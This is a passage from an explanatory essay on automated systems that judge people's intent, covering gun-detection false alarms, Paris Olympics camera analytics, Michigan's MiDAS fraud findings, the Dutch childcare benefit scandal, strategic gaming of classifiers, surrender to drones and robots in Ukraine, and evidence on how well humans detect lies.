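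Allen is black, and his family and others said that the system was racially biased. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that it was not. A single false alarm cannot show how often the software is wrong, or whether its error rates differ between groups, which would take a comparison of many alerts. The company and the school district defended the technology after the incident. A news report carried by ArcaMax mentions that an Omnilert system made the opposite error at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when it failed to detect the gun used in a shooting.

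### Eight kinds of event at the Paris Olympics

The French authorities counted thousands of alerts from ordinary use, so their figures depend less on one notorious mistake. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse security camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) officially assesses the trial, which covered the 2024 Olympics and Paralympics. Such software appeals to operators like the national railway, SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

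The software searched for eight preset events: a person or vehicle entering a forbidden area, movement in the wrong direction, a crowd that was too dense, a sudden crowd movement, an abandoned object, a weapon, a fire, and a person on the ground after a fall. It used shapes, positions and movements in the picture, but could not use facial recognition or other biometric data. When it detected an event, it alerted a human operator, who decided what to do.

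The main results came from SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the Paris police:

| Event | User and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Entering a forbidden area | SNCF, 56 days | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Dense crowd | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
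| Wrong direction | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software did best at detecting events defined by position or number, such as whether a person was inside a line on the ground. Even judging position caused trouble, because in a flat image someone standing on a platform can appear to be on the track. At one site, the software mistook branches, animals and insects for intruders.

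Abandonment is harder because it depends on the relation between an object and its owner. The software could wrongly flag a suitcase whose owner was standing next to it but outside the picture, or sitting beside it in clothes the same colour as the floor. It could also miss an abandoned bag if another traveller stopped nearby, because it couldn't tell the traveller from the owner. It couldn't identify anyone, partly because the law rules out biometrics to protect privacy. The owner, or a guard who had seen the bag arrive, could have said whose it was.

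During the Olympics, software sent SNCF 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false, mostly because the software mistook station furniture, puddles and reflections for luggage. Another 81 were for cleaning equipment that had been left unattended, leaving 21 useful alerts. The software also sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

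Only one of the eight events, a person on the ground, directly required the software to distinguish something deliberate from something accidental, because a person who has collapsed can have the same shape as one who has chosen to lie down. The results were very poor, but the software failed at something simpler than reading intent. In the police's preliminary tests it confused people with any object of similar size, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. It also did badly at detecting fires, which doesn't require judging intent, because it confused them with car lights and illuminated signs. The trial therefore doesn't show that software handles objects well and behaviour badly.

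The results for crowd movements show even less. The software had to distinguish a rush from a group walking calmly in the same direction, and users set the speed needed to trigger an alert so high that there were hardly any. RATP received none during the Olympics, and the police received two during the Paralympics, neither of them false. High thresholds also explain some of the good results for dense crowds.

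Correct alerts often did not show what a person intended. RATP counted 1,222 correct alerts for people in forbidden areas, but only 11 of them mattered operationally. The person on the track might be a maintenance worker, someone looking for a place to urinate or a saboteur, and the software raised the same alert for all three. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes a technical false positive, where the software gets the event wrong, from an operational one, where it gets the event right but nobody needs to act. Technical accuracy therefore greatly overstates how well the software found dangerous people.

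Few of these alerts led to an intervention. SNCF intervened three times during the Olympics, each time for an intrusion. The evaluators attributed this partly to the unusually large number of police and staff present, who would have noticed most problems themselves. They judged the system's practical value to be limited, but thought it had some because it could direct an operator's attention to places with few patrols.

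The figures cover false positives much better than false negatives. Finding missed events requires watching all the footage or staging events, and the users rarely did either. At the rowing venue, the software detected two police patrols that had entered a monitored area. The police did not check for missed patrols until the evaluators asked, and they found none.

The city of Cannes ran later trials with another company's software. At its film festival in May 2024, the system produced 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go to the scene. The system reported guns when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and missed some that police officers were carrying close to their bodies. By the Christmas market that year, the city had chosen lower cameras, raised the alarm threshold and adjusted the settings with the supplier. The software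 now detected soldiers' rifles, but it still confused bag straps and pushchairs with weapons. Across all the events, officers went to check only one alert, which was for a blunt replica sword that someone had won at the funfair.

These later results show that careful installation can remove many errors without changing the list of events, but not that the software could tell a dangerous sword from a prize. In 2025, the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, found the overall results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. A government amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed continuing the trial until 31 December 2030. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026), a law of August 2026 extended the trial to that date and added certain buildings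 and public places at particular risk.

### How Michigan turned a blank form into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer determine a person's purpose, which the French software had left to a human operator. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. For almost two years the system could issue a finding of fraud, which is a finding about intent, without any employee looking at the case.

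A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case that claimants brought against agency officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. At that stage the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. MiDAS compared information from claimants with information from employers and flagged discrepancies. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. MiDAS issued a finding of fraud if no answer arrived within ten days, and certain answers could also lead to one.

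Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread the total evenly over all thirteen weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in January, lost her job at the end of the month and claimed benefits in February and March. She truthfully reported no earnings for those weeks. Spreading her January wages over the quarter gives $500 a week, so MiDAS would find $500 of unreported income in every week she claimed. A phone call to her employer's payroll office or a payslip from her could have shown which weeks she had worked.

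The questionnaire was supposed to give her that chance. But the agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and it examined claims up to six years old. People who had moved might not receive a letter either.

MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. It is evidence of fraud only if dishonest claimants are more likely than honest ones to leave it unanswered. Suppose 80% of dishonest claimants ignore the questionnaire, and 70% of honest claimants don't answer because they never see it. If one in ten flagged claimants is dishonest, a missing answer raises the probability of fraud from 10% to about 11%.

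After a finding against a claimant, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some claimants learned of the accusation only when the agency began to collect.

The agency first reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made by itself and concluded that 93% were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 showed that 85% of the 40,195 automatic findings from October 2013 to August 2015 were wrong, or about 34,000 cases. It also covered 22,589 findings in which employees had played some part, and 44% of those, about 10,000, were wrong.

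A finding counts as wrong here if the agency could not uphold the accusation of fraud. Some of these claimants may still have received too much money by mistake. The figures are shares of accusations, not of all the claims MiDAS checked, and they don't show how many fraudulent claims it missed. The error rate was lower when employees were involved, which suggests that they helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with employees involved, 44% of the accusations were wrong, so their involvement did not make the process reliable.

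Lawsuits slowly ended the practice. The agency had stopped making fully automatic findings by the time it settled a federal case in early 2017. In that settlement, it agreed to review past findings. It refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants whose property the state had taken without due process could sue it for damages under the state constitution. That October the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

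### "Intent or gross negligence" in the Netherlands

The Michigan agency at least sent a question before deciding on intent. The Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefit, could infer intent from the size of a family's debt.

The Dutch state paid most of a family's childcare costs in advance, and parents paid the rest. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A family that received €9,000 and owed €1,000 of its own, but had receipts for only €900, could have to repay the full €9,000. A parliamentary committee of inquiry described this all-or-nothing practice in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The country's highest administrative court had upheld the practice until October 2019.

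Parents in debt could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The tax office refused such a plan to anyone it had labelled "opzet/grove schuld" (intent or gross negligence). The label also blocked the usual voluntary route to restructuring debts. The label was a judgement about the parent's state of mind, and in principle an official had to base it on what that parent had done.

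Officials often relied on general rules instead of examining the individual. Under one reported rule, a debt of more than €3,000 was enough for the label. The amount was easy to look up, but it depended more on how harsh the recovery rule was than on whether the parent had been dishonest. The family with the missing €100 would have passed the threshold three times over. The tax office later re-examined the labels and found that more than nine in ten of those it checked were unjustified.

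The tax office did not know why the receipts fell short. The parents usually did, and a childminding agency might have had the records, but the office did not always make it possible to supply them. In 2017, the National Ombudsman investigated the office's treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped. His report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, criticised the office for halting payments before establishing that anything was wrong and for failing to tell parents clearly which documents it still needed. Parents who sent the wrong papers or gave up looked much like parents who were hiding something.

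The harm done by the label is hard to separate from the harm done by the debts. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the debts pushed people into poverty and out of their homes. The label itself made repayment unaffordable. A family that owes €9,000 and can spare €50 a month needs a plan based on its income, because repaying the debt over two years takes €375 a month. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. It also created separate compensation for people wrongly given the label, set at 30% of the debt concerned.

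The tax office also used a computer model, separate from the label, to select applications for closer checks. The model influenced who came under suspicion, and officials applied the label afterwards. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk.

### Four causes of failure

These cases went wrong for at least four reasons, and each needs a different fix. The critics' objection would suggest only one reason, that the system's variables could not determine what the person was or intended.

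A missing variable is a relevant fact that never enters the system. The Patriot crew lacked the wider air picture, and the French software had no data on who owned a given suitcase. This cause fits the objection best. The fix is to obtain the fact or, where nobody can, to stop drawing conclusions that depend on it.

A bad proxy leads to a wrong conclusion even when the measured value is accurate. The Dutch families did owe more than €3,000, and the Tornado was descending in a way that fitted the missile criteria, so more precise measurements would not have helped. Designers can often find such errors before anyone is hurt if they ask how many harmless people would show the same value. The Patriot's designers could have compared the missile criteria with the landing routes of friendly aircraft.

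The Patriot computer treated the Tornado's dead IFF as a sign of hostility when combined with its flight profile. Michigan's system treated unanswered questionnaires as a sign of dishonesty. A system that judges people needs a separate category for "no answer", and its designers need to find out how often innocent people fall into it. Treating silence as guilt is especially hard on people who don't know they were asked a question, because they don't know they need to respond. This is one reason why rights of notice and appeal matter.

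Reviewers in Baltimore County dismissed the alert, but the correction was not passed on and a student was still handcuffed. This was an organisational failure, and the same thing could happen after a mistaken phone call from a neighbour. It is a reason not to use such a system carelessly, but it is weak evidence that the system's variables are inadequate.

The causes often combine. In Michigan, averaged wages were a bad proxy for weekly earnings, the dates of employment were missing, and a failure to reply was treated as confirming the accusation. Putting a human at the end of the process would not have been enough either. Humans fired the Patriot, called the police to the school and labelled the Dutch parents. They mostly had the same few facts as the machine or the rule, and were sometimes told to trust it.

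None of this evidence gives a general error rate for systems that judge people by fixed variables, because known failures are a selected sample. Investigators study the aircraft that a battery shot down, not the thousands of tracks that it correctly ignored, which makes such systems look worse than they are. Other errors never become known, as when a fraud check passes a cheat or an honest claimant pays a penalty because fighting it seems hopeless, and these gaps make the systems look better. Michigan's 85% describes one agency's accusations over 22 months. Even the French figures, which include routine alerts as well as notorious ones, don't show how many dangerous events the cameras recorded without anyone noticing.

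## What happens when people deceive the system?

Unlike the Tornado's crew, the boy with the crisp packet and the Dutch parents, attackers and cheats often try to deceive the system, and they can find out which variables it uses. A variable that predicted intent in past data may then stop predicting it, because the data came from people who had no reason to change how they appeared to the system.

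The anthropologist Suchman (2016) argued in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that opponents in combat "work hard and ingeniously" to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. She contrasted this with the settings in which automation had succeeded. The contrast is too sharp, since spam filters work fairly well against people who constantly try to evade them. But a spam filter's mistakes do little harm and its users notice many of them within a day, so its designers can keep correcting it, which a weapon's designers can rarely do.

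### Books in the attic

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books before applying. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Keeping the classifier secret helps only for a while, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out how it judges people from its decisions.

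Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant, who knows it, may then change their own variables at some cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by what they were like before they changed anything. A Contestant whom the classifier would otherwise reject follows a simple rule:

change if cost of the cheapest sufficient change < gain from acceptance

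Suppose that children from homes with more than 200 books tend to do well, that a book costs £5 and that a place at the school is worth £500 to every family. If the school requires 200 books, families with as few as 101 will buy the rest. If it requires 300, only families that already own more than 200 will find it worth buying the rest. The school then admits the children who tend to do well, but a family with 201 books has to buy 99 more that nobody will read.

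Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs have this kind of simple structure, a computer can efficiently find a classifier that is close to the best possible against people who respond to it. For costs in general, even getting near the best is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large case. They also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Removing the link from a spam message defeats its purpose, so the researchers based the costs roughly on the revenue a spammer would lose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost estimates were partly wrong.

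Later researchers treat this as one case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the behaviour it is meant to predict. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) again describes finding the best classifier as intractable. It also considers weaker goals, such as finding a stable classifier, which its designers would have no reason to change after seeing how people responded.

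All of this assumes that the designers know roughly what people gain from being accepted and how much they must sacrifice to make a change. A school can guess at both, but the guards at a checkpoint may have no idea, and an attacker who expects to die there might sacrifice almost anything.

### Signals that are hard to fake

The higher book requirement works because it is too expensive for the families the school wants to exclude. The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of signal in 1973, using the example of education. A degree can tell an employer that someone is capable, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that capable people find it easier to get. In general, a signal separates honest people from dishonest ones if:

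cost to an honest person < gain from acceptance < cost to a dishonest person

A good signal also costs honest people very little, but the book requirement costs the family with 201 books £495 for a place worth £500.

Most of the variables that a camera can record are easy to fake, because anyone can put on a courier's jacket or walk slowly. A user can just as easily tell an AI model that a request has a harmless purpose. An appointment is much better evidence if the guardhouse can confirm it by phoning the visitor's employer. A real repairman doesn't have to do anything extra, while an attacker needs an accomplice at the company or has to fool a second person. A system can use this evidence only if its designers have given it access to the appointments.

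### When most attackers look ordinary

At the checkpoint described earlier, the classifier detected 95% of attackers and raised a false alarm for 5% of harmless people. Suppose the attackers learn what it looks for, and 80% of them manage to look like everyone else. The classifier then flags those 80% at the same rate as harmless people:

detection rate = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%

Of the 10 attackers among 10,000 people, the system now flags 2.3 on average instead of 9.5. It still raises about 500 false alarms, so the total number of alarms falls only from 509 to 502. A commander who checked the system by counting alarms wouldn't notice that it was missing more attackers. Retesting it on the old recordings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would still score 95%.

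Lowering the threshold would catch some disguised attackers, but it would also stop many harmless people. If the disguised attackers have the same values on the variables as harmless people, the classifier can flag half of them only by flagging half of the harmless people too. That would mean stopping about 5,000 people to catch about four more attackers.

Mimicry also harms the people whom the attackers imitate. Suppose 200 harmless couriers pass through the checkpoint, and the eight disguised attackers dress as couriers. Now 8 of the 208 people who look like couriers are attackers, or nearly 4%. A guard who searches anyone with more than a 2% chance of being an attacker will now search every courier, though the real couriers are behaving as they always have. A 4% chance doesn't justify shooting couriers, but frightened soldiers who have just lost a friend to an attacker dressed as one may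 shoot them anyway.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows a good deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. In 1944 an American unit in France set out inflatable tanks to mislead the Germans about where the real ones were. An army that fools an autonomous weapon in the same way breaks no rule, and the weapon's designers should expect it.

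The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. Examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. A soldier who hides in a hedge and shoots is using a ruse, while one who dresses as a farmer to get close enough to shoot is committing perfidy. The law distinguishes the two largely because perfidy harms the people imitated. Soldiers will stop trusting farmers if attackers often pretend to be farmers.

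Lawyers could argue about whether someone can commit perfidy against a machine, because the article refers to an adversary's confidence and a classifier has no confidence to betray. It seems sensible to treat the people who launched the weapon as the adversary, since they relied on it to spare anyone who looked protected. Otherwise fighters could freely disguise themselves as civilians whenever a machine alone identified targets, and civilians would suffer once the designers responded.

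Even a lawful decoy can put civilians in danger if a weapon ignores what surrounds its target. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) discusses the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that detects a radar signal, looks it up in a database and attacks the source unless the signal is friendly. The signal doesn't show whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or a hospital roof, so the Harpy would attack even if someone had unlawfully put the radar on a hospital.

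### Can a machine recognise a surrender?

Deception does the most damage when it involves surrender, because surrender saves the lives of so many soldiers, both those who give up and those who would have died fighting them. Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) was the first long ethical treatment of the problem. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't recognise surrender, but he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

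Part of the difficulty is perception. A machine might identify an enemy soldier as a heat source the size of a body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is harder for the machine to tell that the soldier has dropped the firearm, left cover and raised his hands. Computer vision has improved a lot since 2015, so this part of Sparrow's argument is weaker now.

His other point, which has lasted better, is that recognising a surrender means recognising a set of intentions, because the actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that they could not reasonably miss it. If the law requires only that the soldier clearly express his intention, a machine has to recognise what counts as a clear expression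 in his army and situation, but it doesn't have to read his mind.

Armies could reduce this difficulty by agreeing on a signal, such as an electronic beacon that Sparrow considers, which would broadcast surrender on a set frequency. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, less so for every infantryman, and "wildly implausible" for irregular militias. The weapon would still need to recognise other signals unless armies agreed that nobody could surrender to it without a beacon. Under that agreement, the weapon might kill a soldier who stood in the open with his hands up if he had lost his beacon or its battery had died. Sparrow leaves open whether this would be acceptable. The law forbids armies to order that there be no survivors, but no arrangement can guarantee that the enemy will see every attempt to surrender.

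A beacon also doesn't prevent lying, because a soldier who means to go on fighting can press the button as easily as one who has given up. Raising hands is just as easy to fake if the weapon then flies away. Sparrow points out that soldiers could surrender whenever such a weapon was in a position to kill them and start fighting again once it had gone. If the weapon didn't send or keep a recording, people might never find out. The more reliably it spares people with raised hands, the more tempting this becomes.

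Even soldiers who surrender honestly may fight again. If the weapon cannot take prisoners and no troops arrive to do so, Sparrow thinks the soldiers would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. The other side might then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he says would be disastrous.

Once a unit has feigned surrender, the weapon also has to respond correctly when soldiers from that unit raise their hands again. Sparrow accepts that soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering, if they can reasonably conclude that the surrender is false. Under the earlier threshold formula, the attacker might need to be more than 90% sure of this, and one ambush last week is far too little evidence. Designers could make a machine apply that threshold more consistently than an officer could make frightened soldiers apply it, but they would still need a way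 to estimate the probability that a surrender is false.

Sparrow considers several ways to avoid the problem. A weapon that attacked only people who were firing would never hit anyone who had stopped fighting, but enemies would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which isn't perfidy. Asking a human for permission before each attack would return the judgement to a person, but the weapon would be slower and couldn't operate without a radio link. He prefers to limit such weapons to kinds of combat in which surrender is easy to recognise or rare. Tank crews, for instance, surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, while pilots in air combat have no widely agreed way to surrender.

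The time between launch and strike also matters. A torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls sinking it a tragedy but not a war crime. He finds it harder to excuse someone who releases a weapon to hunt over a wide area for a long time, because no human has checked whether any particular target has surrendered.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

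Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones since at least 2022, which might suggest that Sparrow was too pessimistic. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme, in which a soldier texts to arrange a time to leave the front line, waits for a drone and follows it with his hands up. This procedure is close to the agreed signal Sparrow had in mind, and a soldier needs only a phone to use it.

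The signal is also fairly reliable. The soldier has to leave cover, walk across open ground and end up a prisoner, which a man who wants to stop fighting will accept much more readily than one who wants to continue. From the text message, the Ukrainians also know before they see him that someone plans to surrender there.

Recent reports describe surrenders to ground robots and to flying drones, but people were controlling those machines wherever the reports say who was:

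| Reported surrender | Role of people | How sure is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two soldiers, summer 2025 | A pilot miles away controlled the robots and drones | The unit's claim to be first is hard to corroborate |
| Three soldiers near Pokrovsk, January 2026 | An operator at a distance, with software that helps find targets | The manufacturer's video is unverified |
| Three soldiers near Pokrovsk, July 2026 | A pilot flew a drone with a loudspeaker | The Ukrainian regiment published the video |
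| More than 250 soldiers, autumn 2026 | Operators controlled armed robots from command centres, and soldiers guarded the prisoners | CNN could not verify the video or the claims |

The first case comes from *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), and the last from *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026). *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю*, by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал (2026), describes the July case, in which the three men followed the drone to the Ukrainian lines at the end of a two-day operation.

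Reports of the January case conflict. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, but *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes a system that lets a human operator work from a safe distance. The second account fits better with RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), which explains that people still control most ground robots remotely and that the robots' autonomy tends to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the unit in the 2025 case, told CNN that a human must always make the final decision.

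These cases show that soldiers can surrender to people through a machine, but not that a classifier can recognise a surrender, because a person was probably watching the video feed each time. They may also make remote control look more reliable than it is, since the Ukrainian army and the robot's manufacturer choose which videos to publish and have little reason to publish one in which an operator misread a surrender. Remote control also depends on the link between operator and machine, which jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt. If the link fails, the surrender will go unnoticed unless the machine can recognise it itself.

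Robots do have one advantage in accepting a surrender. Oleg Fedorishin, head of research and development at the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, told Business Insider that a man who pretends to surrender might attack the soldiers who approach him or set off a grenade. If a robot approaches instead, he will destroy only "some metal", according to Antena 3's Romanian report on the interview, *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*. In the threshold formula, this makes a false negative, or holding fire on a man who is pretending, much less harmful. If killing a man who has really surrendered is 999 times as bad as losing a robot, the operator should hold fire unless he is more than 99.9% sure that the surrender is false. The operator can order the man to take off his equipment and lie down, as the three soldiers did in the January video, and wait while he does it. Fedorishin thought Ukrainian troops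 were probably nearby in such operations, so someone may still have to approach the prisoner eventually.

### People who mislead without meaning to

A person who follows orders slowly may be planning an attack or may not have understood them. A deaf man doesn't hear the shout to stop. Someone with Parkinson's disease may be unable to keep his hands still, and a man with an injured shoulder may raise only one arm. Fear makes some people run and others freeze. A driver who doesn't speak the soldiers' language might mistake a raised palm for a greeting and keep going.

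An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for such people. Suppose 200 of the 9,990 harmless people at the checkpoint move unusually because of a disability, and the classifier flags 120 of them. If it flags 380 of the others, its overall false alarm rate is still 5%. But it flags 60% of the disabled people and under 4% of everyone else, about fifteen times the rate. The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone whose walk sets off the alarm one day will walk the same way the next.

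Efforts to stop deception can make this worse. A procedure that requires everyone to raise both hands, walk backwards and kneel is designed to be hard to follow while reaching for a weapon, but it is also hard or impossible for a man with one arm or a bad knee. The condition for an honest signal has to hold for every honest person, not just the average one. A guard who sees a crutch can shout a different instruction, but a system can adapt only if its designers thought of crutches and gave people another way to comply.

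### Fooling one guard or every copy of a classifier

Instead of imitating another group, people can also block a sensor, feed it false signals, or target the software. Researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a learned classifier misclassify it, even when a human sees nothing odd. A guard looking at the same scene may therefore catch the error, while a disguise that fools the camera will often fool the guard too.

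People fall for tricks as well, and the inflatable tanks were there to fool them. Kottasová and Vlasova write that the Ukrainian operation of 2026 used "Trojan" armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives, and the name suggests that Russian soldiers took them for ordinary vehicles. Sparrow acknowledges that soldiers often fail to recognise surrender, with tragic results. He describes three standards that people might apply to a machine: it could match what soldiers actually do, match what a soldier making every reasonable effort would do, or be nearly perfect. By the lowest standard, vulnerability to deception counts against a machine only if the machine is easier to deceive than soldiers are.

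Identical classifiers can be easier to fool repeatedly than human guards, even if a single guard and a single classifier are equally easy to fool. Suppose a random disguise has a 30% chance of fooling a guard and the same chance of fooling a classifier, and an attacker has to pass three checkpoints. If the guards make their mistakes independently, his chance of getting past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the checkpoints use identical classifiers and the disguise looks the same to each, his chance remains 30%, because whatever fools the first will fool the others. An attacker with a copy of the classifier does even better, because he can test disguises beforehand until one works.

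Real guards don't make their mistakes independently. They have the same training and often the same prejudices, so their figure would lie somewhere between the two. Classifiers also differ if each checkpoint trains its own, but a manipulated image that fools one often fools others trained for the same task.

A shared classifier is also easier to repair. Once the designers learn of a successful disguise, they may be able to correct every copy within days, whereas an army has to retrain its guards one by one, and some will forget. How much this helps depends on how soon anyone notices the deception. When a bomb goes off at a checkpoint, the designers learn that an attacker got through, though perhaps not how. A benefit cheat who learns which answers the software accepts can use them every month and share them with friends without leaving any sign of the fraud.

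## Do people judge intent better?

The guard in that comparison was as easy to fool as the classifier. According to the objection's fourth premise, he should usually do better, because he can use context that the machine lacks. Researchers have tested people on several related tasks, such as spotting liars and predicting which defendants will miss a court date. The results are mostly evidence against the general premise, but they also show that a few people use context well.

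### Spotting a liar

Detecting lies is a convenient test of judging intent, because liars intend to mislead and the experimenters know who is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who judged others. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

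These experiments typically used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines this design. Outside the laboratory, the proportions are different. If one statement in ten were a lie, the same people would judge about 60% of statements correctly, because they tend to believe what they hear. But only about 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies.

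Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked at individual judges' scores instead of averages. The best scores were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have managed, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations and concluded that the second mattered more. Its analysis of the signs that people associate with lying used 153 samples. In the terms used earlier, most of the error is irreducible for anyone who can observe only the liar's behaviour, so training people to watch more closely would achieve little.

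But these experiments mostly test people without context. The participants judge strangers on the spot, without special aids, and can't check their stories. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a recent lie, most mentioned information from other people, physical evidence or a confession. A critic can therefore accept the 54% figure and still believe that people judge intent better with context, but can't assume that a soldier will see hostility in a stranger's face.

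### Nervous passengers

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made something close to that assumption. From 2007 it sent officers to airports to look for passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the TSA had started the programme without validating its scientific basis. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) put the programme's cost at about $900 million by late 2013.

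For the same report, GAO examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. The meta-analyses found that people identify deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. The TSA revised its list of signs, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 remaining signs. In a later review, GAO noted that the TSA still had no data on whether the programme worked.

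The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the officers were useless, because attackers are so rare among airline passengers that even a good programme might go years without encountering one. The case is also an imperfect comparison between people and machines, since an officer with a list of 36 signs is working from fixed variables too. But he can ask a sweating passenger what is wrong and learn that she is afraid of flying.

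### Meehl's broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. People were clearly more accurate in only a few. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats it as well established that statistical models predict better than people.

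Meehl also gave the best-known argument for allowing exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts, with a probability of 0.9, that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs, perhaps because they are too rare, but the injury means he won't go, so anyone who knows about it should ignore the formula.

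But people often treat irrelevant facts as if they were as informative as a broken leg. Suppose the formula predicts a visit on each of 1,000 evenings and is wrong on 100 of them, 10 because of the professor's broken leg. A colleague who overrides it on those 10 evenings reduces the errors to 90. But suppose she also overrides it on 40 other evenings because the professor looks tired, and his tiredness makes no difference to whether he goes. She will be wrong on about 36 of those evenings and right on 4, which raises the total to about 122. Although she was right about the leg, she would have made about 22 fewer errors by following the formula every time.

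This is the strongest case for the fourth premise, but it also limits it. A person who knows a decisive fact outside the list can judge better than the machine, but only if she can tell decisive facts from merely interesting ones.

Formulas don't always predict better than people either, even when they use many variables. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 variables to score the risk posed by defendants, predicted no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

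### What would the jailed defendants have done?

American bail decisions offer a large-scale test. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and must predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The judge sees the defendant and hears from lawyers, while an algorithm has only the file.

Comparing judges and algorithms fairly is hard because the outcomes are missing for everyone the judge jails. If an algorithm would have released a man the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come to court. Jailed defendants may also be riskier than released ones with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file.

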